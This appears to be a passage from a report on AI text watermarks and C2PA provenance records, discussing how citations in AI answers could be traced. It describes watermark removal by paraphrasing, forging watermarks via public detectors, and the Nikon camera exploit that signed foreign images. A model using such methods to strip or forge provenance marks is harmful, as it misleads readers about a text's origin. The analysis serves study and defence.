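Predictable wording is harder to watermark. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the watermark raises a model's chance of picking a green token from 25% to 71%. But if a red token originally had a 99% chance of being picked, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to 7%. A stricter version forbids red tokens and can be detected in only 16 tokens, but it also forbids the right word whenever that word is red.

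### Tournaments

Green lists make a model choose slightly different words than it otherwise would. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can leave the word probabilities unchanged and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" both fit and a random number normally determines which one the model uses.

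SynthID-Text selects each token through a tournament, which Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The software might draw eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. A function of the key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a number, and the candidate with the higher number in each pair advances. A different function scores the remaining four, another scores the last two, and the winner becomes the next token. Because the numbers change with the preceding words, "overcast" wins in some sentences and "grey" in others, about as often as the model would have chosen each without the tournament. The tournament has no effect when all eight candidates are the same word.

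The detector recomputes the numbers for every token in a text and averages them. Tokens that won tournaments tend to have high numbers, so marked text has a higher average than unmarked text.

Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users gave marked and unmarked responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at rates that did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising because Google used the mode that preserves the model's probabilities in any single response. Google ran the test itself and published only totals. Nemecek and colleagues have since compared marked and unmarked prose from two open models and found that the watermark made no more difference than rerunning the model with a new random seed.

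Both tests measured quality. The Gemini test didn't measure how often a detector would recognise a response pasted into a website. Nature Asia reports that the researchers assessed detection separately, on publicly available models. They also offered a mode with a stronger signal and slightly lower quality.

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, combines the random lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's proposal to use the key to generate the random numbers that select each token. A fixed key makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI reduces this repetition by limiting how much of the model's natural randomness the watermark can use.

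### Error-correcting codes

Cryptographers have also built watermarks from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover a message when some of its bits arrive wrong. The simplest code repeats each bit several times, so that a majority vote corrects an occasional error. A watermark must also be invisible to anyone without the key, so these watermarks use a code with secret checks. Each check covers a few positions in a string of bits, and a valid string has an even number of ones at those positions. The string looks random to anyone who doesn't know the checks.

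To mark a text, the software labels every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1. Where tokens with either label are plausible, it uses the string to steer the model towards one label. The detector reads the labels back from the text and counts how many checks they pass. Unmarked text passes about half.

Suppose each check covers three positions, and that predictable wording and later editing have together flipped 20% of the bits. A check still passes if none or two of its three bits flipped, which happens 61% of the time. With 1,000 independent checks, the detector would count about 608 passes, far more than the 500 or so expected by chance. The code can therefore tolerate many scattered substitutions. Inserted and deleted words cause more trouble because they shift every later position, and a thorough paraphrase flips close to half the bits, which leaves nothing to detect. Neither SynthID-Text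 nor textGrain uses such a code.

### What survives editing

Recent tests show how much these watermarks depend on long, unedited text. Nemecek and colleagues had the two open models answer 500 open-ended questions with SynthID-Text switched on. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own published figures for textGrain. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark, designed for models that route each token through only some of their parts. In that test, another model paraphrased the marked texts once. All the detectors in the table had a false-positive rate of about 1%.

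| Watermark | Text tested | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 200 tokens of prose | 39% |
| SynthID-Text | 400 tokens of prose | 56% to 59% |
| textGrain | 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% |
| textGrain | 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% |
| textGrain | Text with a quarter of its words changed | 17% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Paraphrased text | 35% and 57% on two models |

The fall to 17% is about what one would expect from the earlier calculation, because textGrain also depends on the four preceding tokens.

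The low figures for SynthID-Text don't show how well Gemini's or Claude's watermark performs. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the numbers, while Google also supplies a trained detector, and companies don't disclose their settings. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting 97.8% of 1,000-token SynthID-Text passages with a similarly simple detector. Part of the difference is due to passage length, and part is probably due to the models, because more predictable wording leaves less room for the watermark.

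SynthID-Text's watermark was barely detectable in computer code, with an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other (guessing gives 0.5). More than a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Facts with only one correct wording are also hard to watermark. Anthropic notes that there is nothing to mark in the second word of *Principia Mathematica*. OpenAI found much lower detection rates on mathematics than on psychology.

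Other designs survive rewriting better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three watermarks that a model applies by following instructions in its prompt. After three rounds of paraphrasing, their AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.87. Translation into French and back lowered the AUROC by at most 0.06. Summarising a text and then expanding the summary did the most damage, reducing one watermark's AUROC to 0.60. By contrast, Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that watermarks like SynthID-Text do not survive translation.

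Paraphrasing can also change how unmarked text scores, as *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary text may therefore wrongly flag more or less than 1% of unmarked text that a model has paraphrased. *WoE Wrote It?* checked for this, and its detector flagged at most 1.1% of the unmarked paraphrases.

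Most articles are longer than 400 tokens (about 300 words), so length should be less of a problem for a whole cited page than for a comment or product review. But the claim a reader wants to check is often a single sentence, and a detector might show that a model wrote much of the page without showing that it wrote that sentence.

### The case that every watermark can be removed

Better engineering may not make watermarks impossible to remove. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably damaging the text. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions about the attacker, who must be able to judge whether a text is still a good response to the prompt and to make small changes that often preserve its quality. Neither ability requires the watermark's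 key or access to its detector.

In the proof, an attacker changes a short passage, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good responses. A detector with few false positives must leave most of those responses unflagged, because otherwise it would also flag a lot of human writing. The final text will therefore probably pass as unmarked, even though the attacker never knew how the watermark worked.

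The argument also assumes that small changes can lead from one good response to most of the others. This is doubtful when a question has only a few acceptable answers, but those answers also leave little room for a watermark. In practice, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed three published text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

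One reply is that a watermark need only catch unaltered text. Google DeepMind (2024) similarly said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" but could be a building block for better tools. This reply seems right for publishers who don't care whether anyone identifies their text as machine written. NewsGuard recognises some content farms by the chatbot error messages in their articles, and a publisher who overlooks those is unlikely to paraphrase every page to remove a watermark.

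That could change if search engines ranked marked pages lower. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had shown that it worked. Propagandists and companies that plant pages for AI systems already have a reason to hide where their text came from.

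Anthropic replies differently, saying that text is arguably no longer AI-generated once every word has been replaced. This is less convincing for checking citations, because a second model that paraphrases an article removes the first model's watermark but keeps the article's claims and mistakes.

### False positives and forgeries

A person may have written a page that a detector flags as watermarked. Developers often set a detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked text, but Dao and colleagues show that this figure can be an average over all the keys a company might have chosen, while the company uses only one. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% of keys flag 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company using one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10% of human text.

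Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each scheme on 12 collections of text. They counted a key as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection's unmarked passages when the target was 1%. On the worst collection for each scheme, 14.7% of the green-list keys were bad, compared with 4.5% for textGrain, which they had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report. The green-list version they tested uses only one preceding token. A key that happens to put common word pairs on the green list raises the count of green tokens in almost any English text. Using four preceding tokens reduces this problem but makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

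The trained SynthID-Text detector was much less reliable. It has no formula for its error rate, so a developer has to choose the threshold by running it on a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used ordinary web pages as that sample, the detector met its target error rate on other pages of the same kind. On Python code, every key performed badly, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. Results also got worse as the time between the sample and the test pages grew. Google and Anthropic may use a different detector or a broader sample, so their error rates could be much lower, but nobody outside the companies can check.

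A stricter threshold fixes the problem for schemes that have a formula. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because 0.5% of 0.5% is 0.0025%. With this threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys, and the green-list detector still caught 99.3% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. The stricter threshold lowers the detection rate more for short passages.

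A false positive can also be deliberate. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) found that an attacker with access to a public detector could forge a watermark, making a text appear to come from a company's model when it doesn't. The researchers tested only their own versions of the watermarks on open models. They propose using two keys. A public detector would use one, and a private test would use both. The private test caught most of the forgeries that had passed the public detector.

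A forged watermark could discredit a human source. Suppose an AI answer cites a nurse's first-hand account of conditions in a hospital, and someone circulates a copy with a forged mark. Readers who take a watermark as proof that a model wrote the text would dismiss her account as made up. She would find it hard to prove them wrong, because she could challenge the result only through the company that holds the key. A European Commission (2026) study of text marking includes difficulty of forgery among its criteria, along with resistance to editing and ease of verification.

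### Who marks text, and who can check it?

The largest American developers now mark some of their models' text, mainly to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the most models. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) describes a public website, opened by Google in October 2026, that checks for SynthID marks only in images, video and audio.

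| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can run the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public text detector on the SynthID website |
| Anthropic | Current Claude models and several older ones, worldwide | Eligible regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and some businesses |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and text from business customers who switch the watermark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

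An ordinary reader therefore can't test a cited page for any of these watermarks. A fact-checker with access to the detectors would have to try each company's separately, because one company's key does not reveal another's watermark. Each extra detector adds false positives. If three independent detectors each flag 1% of human-written pages, about 3% of those pages will be flagged by at least one.

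Companies have reason to restrict access to watermark detectors, since a public one could help people remove or forge marks. OpenAI also cites the risk of errors, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. But most people who might want to check a citation can't use a restricted detector.

If a fact-checker did find a watermark, it would identify the company whose model was involved, which a flag from an ordinary AI-text detector does not. This would help the fact-checker judge whether the source is independent of the answer citing it. If ChatGPT cites a page with OpenAI's watermark, the answer and the page may come from closely related models, and models from the same company are more likely to share mistakes.

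The mark still wouldn't establish where the information came from. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects a beekeeper's spelling, almost every word is hers and there is probably too little to detect. If Claude translates her report, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a mark even though she counted the hives herself. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes the same point about press releases that people draft and Claude tidies up or translates.

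A person who rewrites a model's draft may remove so much of the watermark that it can no longer be detected. That person may or may not have checked the facts while rewriting.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a larger gap. SynthID-Text, textGrain and the green-list scheme all work while the software is choosing tokens, so people who run a model on their own computers can turn the watermark off. Some researchers therefore put the watermark into the model itself. GaussMark, one of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, adds a secret pattern of random noise to some of the model's weights, which users can't easily disable. But developers have to add such a watermark before releasing a model, so it can't help identify text from the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

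### What a missing watermark means

Finding no watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text unless most machine-written text carries one. Suppose that 2,400 of 10,000 pages are machine written, close to the estimated share for the whole web. Suppose also that a single test covers every company's watermark, detects 60% of watermarks after ordinary editing, and wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages.

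If a fifth of the machine-written pages (480) are marked, the test detects 288 of them. It misses the other 2,112 machine-written pages and leaves 7,524 human-written pages unflagged. A page with no detected mark therefore has a 22% chance (2,112 in 9,636) of being machine written, down from 24% before the test.

| Share of machine-written pages with a watermark | Machine written if no mark is found | Machine written if a mark is found |
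|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 79% |
| 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 100% | 11% | 95% |

As with ordinary detectors, false positives matter more when there are fewer true positives to find. If only 5% of machine-written pages are watermarked, about half the pages that test positive would be human written.

Nobody has measured the share of machine-written pages that carry a watermark, but the first row is probably closer to today's web than the last. The estimate that about a quarter of pages are machine written dates from August 2026, when the EU's marking rules took effect, so almost all of those pages existed before Anthropic or OpenAI began marking text. The share should rise as new pages appear, but the older ones will stay unmarked.

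## Can signed provenance records show where a source came from?

Signed provenance records can show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A record is attached to the file and states who made or edited it and with what tools. It can identify a camera or a newspaper as well as a company's model, while a text watermark can only identify the model. These records help with photographs, but text hardly ever carries one.

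The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders in 2021 included Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC. Users see its records under the name Content Credentials.

### What a record contains

A C2PA record is built from assertions, which are statements about the file. One assertion might name the camera, another might list the edits, and another might state that an AI system generated the picture. The camera or editing program then takes these steps:

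1. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of bits that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores it as another assertion.
2. It hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular company or device.

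The signature therefore protects the claim, the claim protects the assertions, and one of the assertions protects the picture. If someone changes a pixel or a recorded edit, a hash no longer matches. A forger could still discard the record and sign a new one with another key, so a validator (a program that checks records) also has a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts.

When an editor crops a signed photograph, her software writes a new record and stores the old one inside it. C2PA calls the earlier file an ingredient. A collage of three photographs has three ingredients, and each can have ingredients of its own, so the records form something like a family tree.

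Files often lose their records before they reach a reader. Even if the record survives, saving a picture in another format changes its bytes, so it no longer matches the hash in the record, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. C2PA therefore allows a looser link, either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its appearance. A validator can use either one to find a copy of the record stored online.

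A record recovered this way is weaker evidence. It contains the hash of the original file, which the altered copy won't match, so someone still has to compare the two pictures. An attacker may also be able to craft a picture whose fingerprint matches someone else's record.

### Checking one news photograph

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a flooded street. The photographer's camera signed it, an editor cropped it, and the newspaper signed the result at 16:20. A reader downloads the file and opens it in a validator, which runs the checks listed in the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*:

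1. The validator finds the newest record in the file, which is the newspaper's, and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the signature with the newspaper's public key and traces the certificate to an authority on its trust list.
3. It checks the timestamp, which an outside service signs to show that the newspaper's signature existed by 16:20.
4. It may check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key.
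5. It recomputes the hash of each assertion, including the one about the crop, and compares it with the claim.
6. It reads the camera's record. It can't recompute the hash of the uncropped photograph, because the file no longer contains that picture, so it relies on the check that the editing software recorded when the editor imported it.
7. It hashes the published picture and compares the result with the hash in the newspaper's record.

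If every check succeeds, the holder of the newspaper's key signed this exact file, apart from any parts the record leaves unprotected. The reader can also see what the newspaper and the camera recorded about its history. If the editor had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the crop would not appear in the record. Under C2PA, the next signer implicitly vouches for such a change, so the reader is mostly trusting the newspaper.

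The record doesn't prove that the street was flooded that day. The photographer could have staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen. C2PA acknowledges that a record can't establish whether a file's content is accurate.

A valid provenance record doesn't prove that a person made the file. The record has a field for whether an AI system created or edited the content, but the signer's software fills it in. A content farm with a certificate could sign a machine-written article as human work, and the signature would still be valid.

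### Text and web pages

Most of the pages that AI systems cite are text, which C2PA was slow to cover. Version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, added plain text documents. Version 2.4 followed in April and has three methods for text. A software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, provides all three.

| Kind of text | Where the record goes |
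|---|---|
| Web page (HTML) | In the head of the page, which browsers do not display, either in full or as a link |
| Structured text, such as source code | In a comment or a block at the top |
| Plain text | In invisible characters within the text |

A publisher can also keep the record in an online store, separate from the text.

The method for web pages suits articles best, but it protects the page's code as well as the article's wording. The library *c2pa_html* hashes the document's bytes, so a news site that inserts a new list of popular stories into the code would have to sign the page again, even if the article hadn't changed. The hash doesn't cover anything a script loads after the browser has opened the page.

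The plain-text method uses 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a visible character, such as the plain and coloured forms of a symbol. Each selector stands for one byte value, so a 5,000-byte record adds 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as there are visible characters in an 800-word article. The record can survive copying and pasting, but a reader who copies only one paragraph won't have the full text that the hash covers.

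According to another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other will work. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode about the method but recommended no action.

No news publisher appears to have announced that it signs its written articles. Even if many signed them, readers of AI answers might not benefit. Generative search engines give their models passages extracted from pages, and text-extraction software usually discards the head of the page, where the signed record is. The search company would have to check the signature when it collected the page and then show the result beside the citation.

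### Who signs, and what platforms keep

C2PA is well established among companies that make tools for producing pictures and video. Leica sold the first camera with built-in signing in 2023. Nikon added it to the Z6III in August 2025, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone signs photographs. OpenAI and Google attach provenance records to AI-generated images. The British government has begun a trial of C2PA on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026).

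Social media platforms have been much worse at passing the records on. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test The Washington Post ran in October 2025. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a record, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description viewers had to click to see.

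Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated images and videos. It ran its first audit in October 2025 and reported its second, from March 2026, in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Test | Material posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | No platform kept the record, and one disclosed that the video was not real |
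| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% labelled; the best platform, Pinterest, labelled 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% |

Labelling improved between the two audits on every platform except Instagram. But a user who sees "AI-generated" under a picture may still be unable to find out who signed its provenance record, because a platform can read the record, add the label and then delete the record.

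Some of the failures came from tools and platforms using different standards. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, explains that Meta's image generator marks its pictures with an IPTC field instead of a C2PA record. Instagram recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

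Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records but sometimes only for internal purposes, and that he expected more of them to display the information within months. The second audit's results partly support what he said. TikTok has since joined the coalition's steering committee, as C2PA (2026) announced in July. Meta was already on that committee when its image generator failed to add C2PA records, so membership is weak evidence of what a company will do.

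### The Nikon certificates

A camera can also sign a picture that it didn't take. Nikon released the Z6III's signing function on 27 August 2025, and within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to misuse it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he copied a picture file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image.

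The camera's software put a valid signature on a false statement, so Horshack didn't need to break any cryptography or steal the camera's key.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then revoked every certificate it had issued, according to a customer email quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Photographers who had used the function honestly also lost their proof, because nobody can use a revoked certificate to tell their pictures from forged ones.

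Revocation only works if validators check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on 22 September that the available validators skipped this check by default, and that Horshack's pictures failed validation when he forced the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, more than half a year after the revocation, Adobe's validator marked the signature on one of his images as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel's report shows that it had taken effect by September.

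### Security and privacy

The Nikon case is one example in a wider security analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They conclude that C2PA should not yet be relied on for journalism or legal evidence. They found several ways to mislead someone who trusts a valid record:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
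- A record can exclude parts of a file from its hash. The Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location, so the researchers could change where a photograph was apparently taken without a validator noticing.
- Records can stop working with age. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.
- C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining how they work.

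C2PA gives privacy reasons for two of the disputed choices. Allowing parts of a file to be excluded lets a photographer remove her location from a signed picture. Revocation checks are optional because they usually involve asking the certificate authority about a specific certificate when someone opens a file, which reveals something about what people are viewing.

Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a validator could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA forbids such lists. This seems a good answer, since it would give C2PA the privacy it wants without leaving revoked certificates in use. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4 adopted none of the rest.

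These attacks matter most when someone has a strong reason to forge a particular file. A content farm doesn't need to forge a signature, because readers don't expect its articles to have one.

Privacy advocates worry instead that a record may reveal too much. Masnick (2026) describes in Techdirt a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. She uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could then identify her, even though she never used AI.

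C2PA answers that its core specification doesn't require anyone's identity, that only optional extensions add it, and that editing software can redact a record. That is true of the standard, but it may not protect the filmmaker, because she has to know that the software stored her name and remember to remove it before she sends the file.

### What the law requires

Most laws on this subject regulate the marking of AI output, and some of them leave out text.

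| Rule | Who must act | Does it cover text? | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems, with a machine-readable mark | Yes | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who publish AI output, with a visible label | Yes, on matters of public interest, with an exemption for reviewed text | 2 August 2026 |
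| California's AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over a million monthly users | No, only images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | Yes | 1 September 2025 |

The EU's later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, its only change to Article 50 was to give systems already on the market four more months to comply with the marking duty, though many people took it for a general delay to the AI Act. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report from the day those months ended, lists text among the outputs the duty covers. Text published before 2 August 2026 needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

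Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). For images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata, the code generally calls for both a signed record and an invisible watermark. For free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, it calls for only a watermark, on the grounds that such text "cannot transport metadata". C2PA's invisible characters are meant to carry metadata in such text, but the code doesn't require them. A model's answer pasted into a website will therefore usually lack a signed record, even if the company has followed the code in full.

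Very short texts are also exempt from the watermark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major AI companies. Many product reviews and forum comments are shorter than that.

Visible labels have a larger exemption. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a publisher need not label AI-generated text that has been through human review or editorial control, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption is sensible, but it means a reader can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article. The publisher may have reviewed a model's draft or ignored the rule.

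California's law requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. An amendment signed in October 2025 will also require large platforms, from January 2027, to show users any provenance information that content carries. That may stop platforms from discarding the records, as they did in the Washington Post's test, but it will do little for articles that never had a provenance record.

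China's measures require AI services to put a visible notice on much of the text they generate and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. Platforms have to check uploads for the hidden label. The measures forbid removing either label, but copying a paragraph into a new page leaves the metadata behind, and a visible notice is easy to delete.

### Other evidence of origin

A dated copy in a web archive is often better evidence than anything attached to the page. If the Internet Archive saved an article in 2019 and the wording hasn't changed since, no recent language model wrote it. The archive is an outside organisation that records the date itself, whereas a publisher can put any date on its own page.

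Many machine-written sites use old domains, so the reader has to compare the wording of the article itself. The archive also lacks many pages, and an early copy is no use for checking anything written this year.

Even an old page may not be independent of the model that cites it, because the model may have learned the claim, or the mistake, from that page during training.

Publisher signatures would help most with impersonation and copying. The padlock in a browser shows that a page came from a particular domain, but a signature could also stay attached to copies of an article published elsewhere. If a news agency signed its reports and newspapers kept the record when they reprinted them, software could recognise that ten articles came from one source. If Penn Medicine signed its health pages, readers could confirm which ones were its own. Both uses depend on publishers signing their work,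 which hardly any seem to have started doing.

Certificates of human authorship address more directly who wrote a text, but most of them rely on the author's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors register books as "Human Authored" since 2025 if they declare that a person wrote them. Such a declaration would be weak evidence if it came from the anonymous owner of a content farm. Other tools record the writing process, including which passages the author typed and which she pasted, but a dishonest author can retype a model's draft by hand.

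Newsrooms have a similar problem with freelancers' articles. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, introduces Made by Humans, a tool meant to protect publishers from running misleading AI-generated material. It could make a newspaper that uses it more trustworthy, but it doesn't give readers a record they can check. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, advises newsrooms not to treat any such tool as a definitive test of what is real or fake.

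### When a record is missing

A missing provenance record is informative only if most trustworthy pages have one. Suppose that 2,400 of 10,000 web pages are machine written, that 1% of the human-written pages carry a valid signature from a known publisher, and that none of the machine-written pages do. Then 9,924 pages have no signature, and 24.2% of those are machine written, compared with 24% of all pages. The share of human-written text that is signed today is probably below 1%. If publishers signed 90% of human-written pages, 76% of unsigned pages would be machine written, and a missing signature would be a real warning.

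Until then, a rule against unsigned sources would exclude nearly everything written before 2026 and most of what people have written since. It would also do the most harm to people with good reasons not to sign, such as a nurse who anonymously describes conditions in her hospital. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and says it doesn't want to create a two-tier system in which unsigned media are always trusted less.

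A missing provenance record is useful evidence only when the publisher is known to sign everything. If a newspaper signed all its photographs, an unsigned picture with its logo would deserve suspicion. But a social media platform may have removed the record, so the reader should first look for the picture on the newspaper's own site.

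## How should tests of AI citations change?

Few web pages carry a watermark or a signed record, so researchers who want to know where cited information came from usually have to trace it themselves, a step the usual citation scores don't require.

Suppose an AI answer about heat pumps makes three claims and has ten citations. Nine of the cited pages support the claims they are cited for, so citation precision is 0.9.

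| Claim | Supporting pages | Where the information comes from | Known origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose by 12% last year | 4 | Four separate primary documents | 4 |
| A heat pump cuts heating bills by 40% | 3 | One machine-written page, which all three repeat | 1 |
| Most heat pumps last 25 years | 2 | No traceable origin | None |

All nine pages count equally toward precision, although the evidence for the three claims is very different. If the claims and sources were like those in the earlier calculation of dependence, four independent documents would make the sales figure 99.6% likely, while three copies of one page would leave the figure for heating bills at 80%. A reader who mistook the copies for independent sources would put the heating figure at 98.5%. Nobody can do the calculation for the 25-year lifespan.

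Researchers have to count origins separately for each claim. The answer has five known origins, but four of them don't help someone who wants to know about heating bills. Researchers also have to judge how reliable each origin is. One official register may be enough to establish when a company was founded, but one origin was not enough to establish the hot dog championship, which the BBC reporter had made up.

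### Four additions

| Addition | How researchers could measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Type and reliability of the source | Record the kind of publisher, its access to the facts and its stake in the answer | A good publisher can print a bad page |
| Distance from the primary source | Count the steps from the cited page back to the document where the information originated | Many pages name no source |
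| Number of independent origins | Group the pages that support a claim by origin, then count the groups | Rewording hides copying |
| Share of machine-written pages | Run a detector on the cited pages and correct for its errors | Error rates differ between kinds of page |

A publisher's stake in the answer depends on the question. A manufacturer's website is good evidence for the price of its heat pumps but poor evidence that they are the best on the market. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores each pairing of a question and a page instead of giving the publisher one score. It also keeps this score separate from whether the page supports the claim.

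A primary source has a distance of 0, and a page that reports it directly has a distance of 1. Karooya's post about the browser experiment had a distance of 1 and still got the percentage wrong, so a short distance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pages with no traceable source need their own category, because readers would take any number to mean that someone had found the primary source.

At 15 minutes a page, tracing 4,000 pages would take 1,000 hours. Tracing a random sample of 400 would take 100 hours and be enough to estimate the share of untraceable pages to within about five percentage points. Researchers should state how long they spent on each page, because longer searches will trace more pages.

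An audit's estimate of the machine-written share should come with the detector's name and version, its error rates on similar pages, and the number of pages nobody could read. Allaham and Diakopoulos published enough of this information for a reader to correct their 16% estimate to a range of 18% to 29%. This correction works for thousands of pages but not for one answer. If the three pages about heating bills are all machine written, a detector that misses 31% of such pages will flag all three only about a third of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

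### Benchmarks that score sources

Several recent benchmarks assess more than whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 web pages that 12 AI models and search tools had cited or returned for 100 questions. The questions came in equal numbers from five existing collections covering shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and posts on Quora. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout, and the accountability or reputation of its owner, author and domain.

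GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast's at 83.4. The other ten systems, including Google's top five search results at 79.9, scored between 78.3 and 81.8. Differences that small mean little, because the researchers had calibrated the grading model on only 45 pages scored by two graduate students. On freshness, the model's scores differed from the students' by an average of 0.91 points out of 5. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that owns Gensee, the search tool in third place.

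Combining eight scores into one also hides serious faults. A page with a hidden owner and a fake author would still score 83 under the benchmark's formula if it got full marks for everything else, and ten of the 12 systems average less than that. The four additions are more useful as separate figures.

SourceBench partly measures distance, since it gives a page full marks for accuracy only if the page cites primary sources such as government data. But it grades each page separately, so three reworded copies of a polished article would all score well.

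Benchmarks for research agents more often look at the citations as a set:

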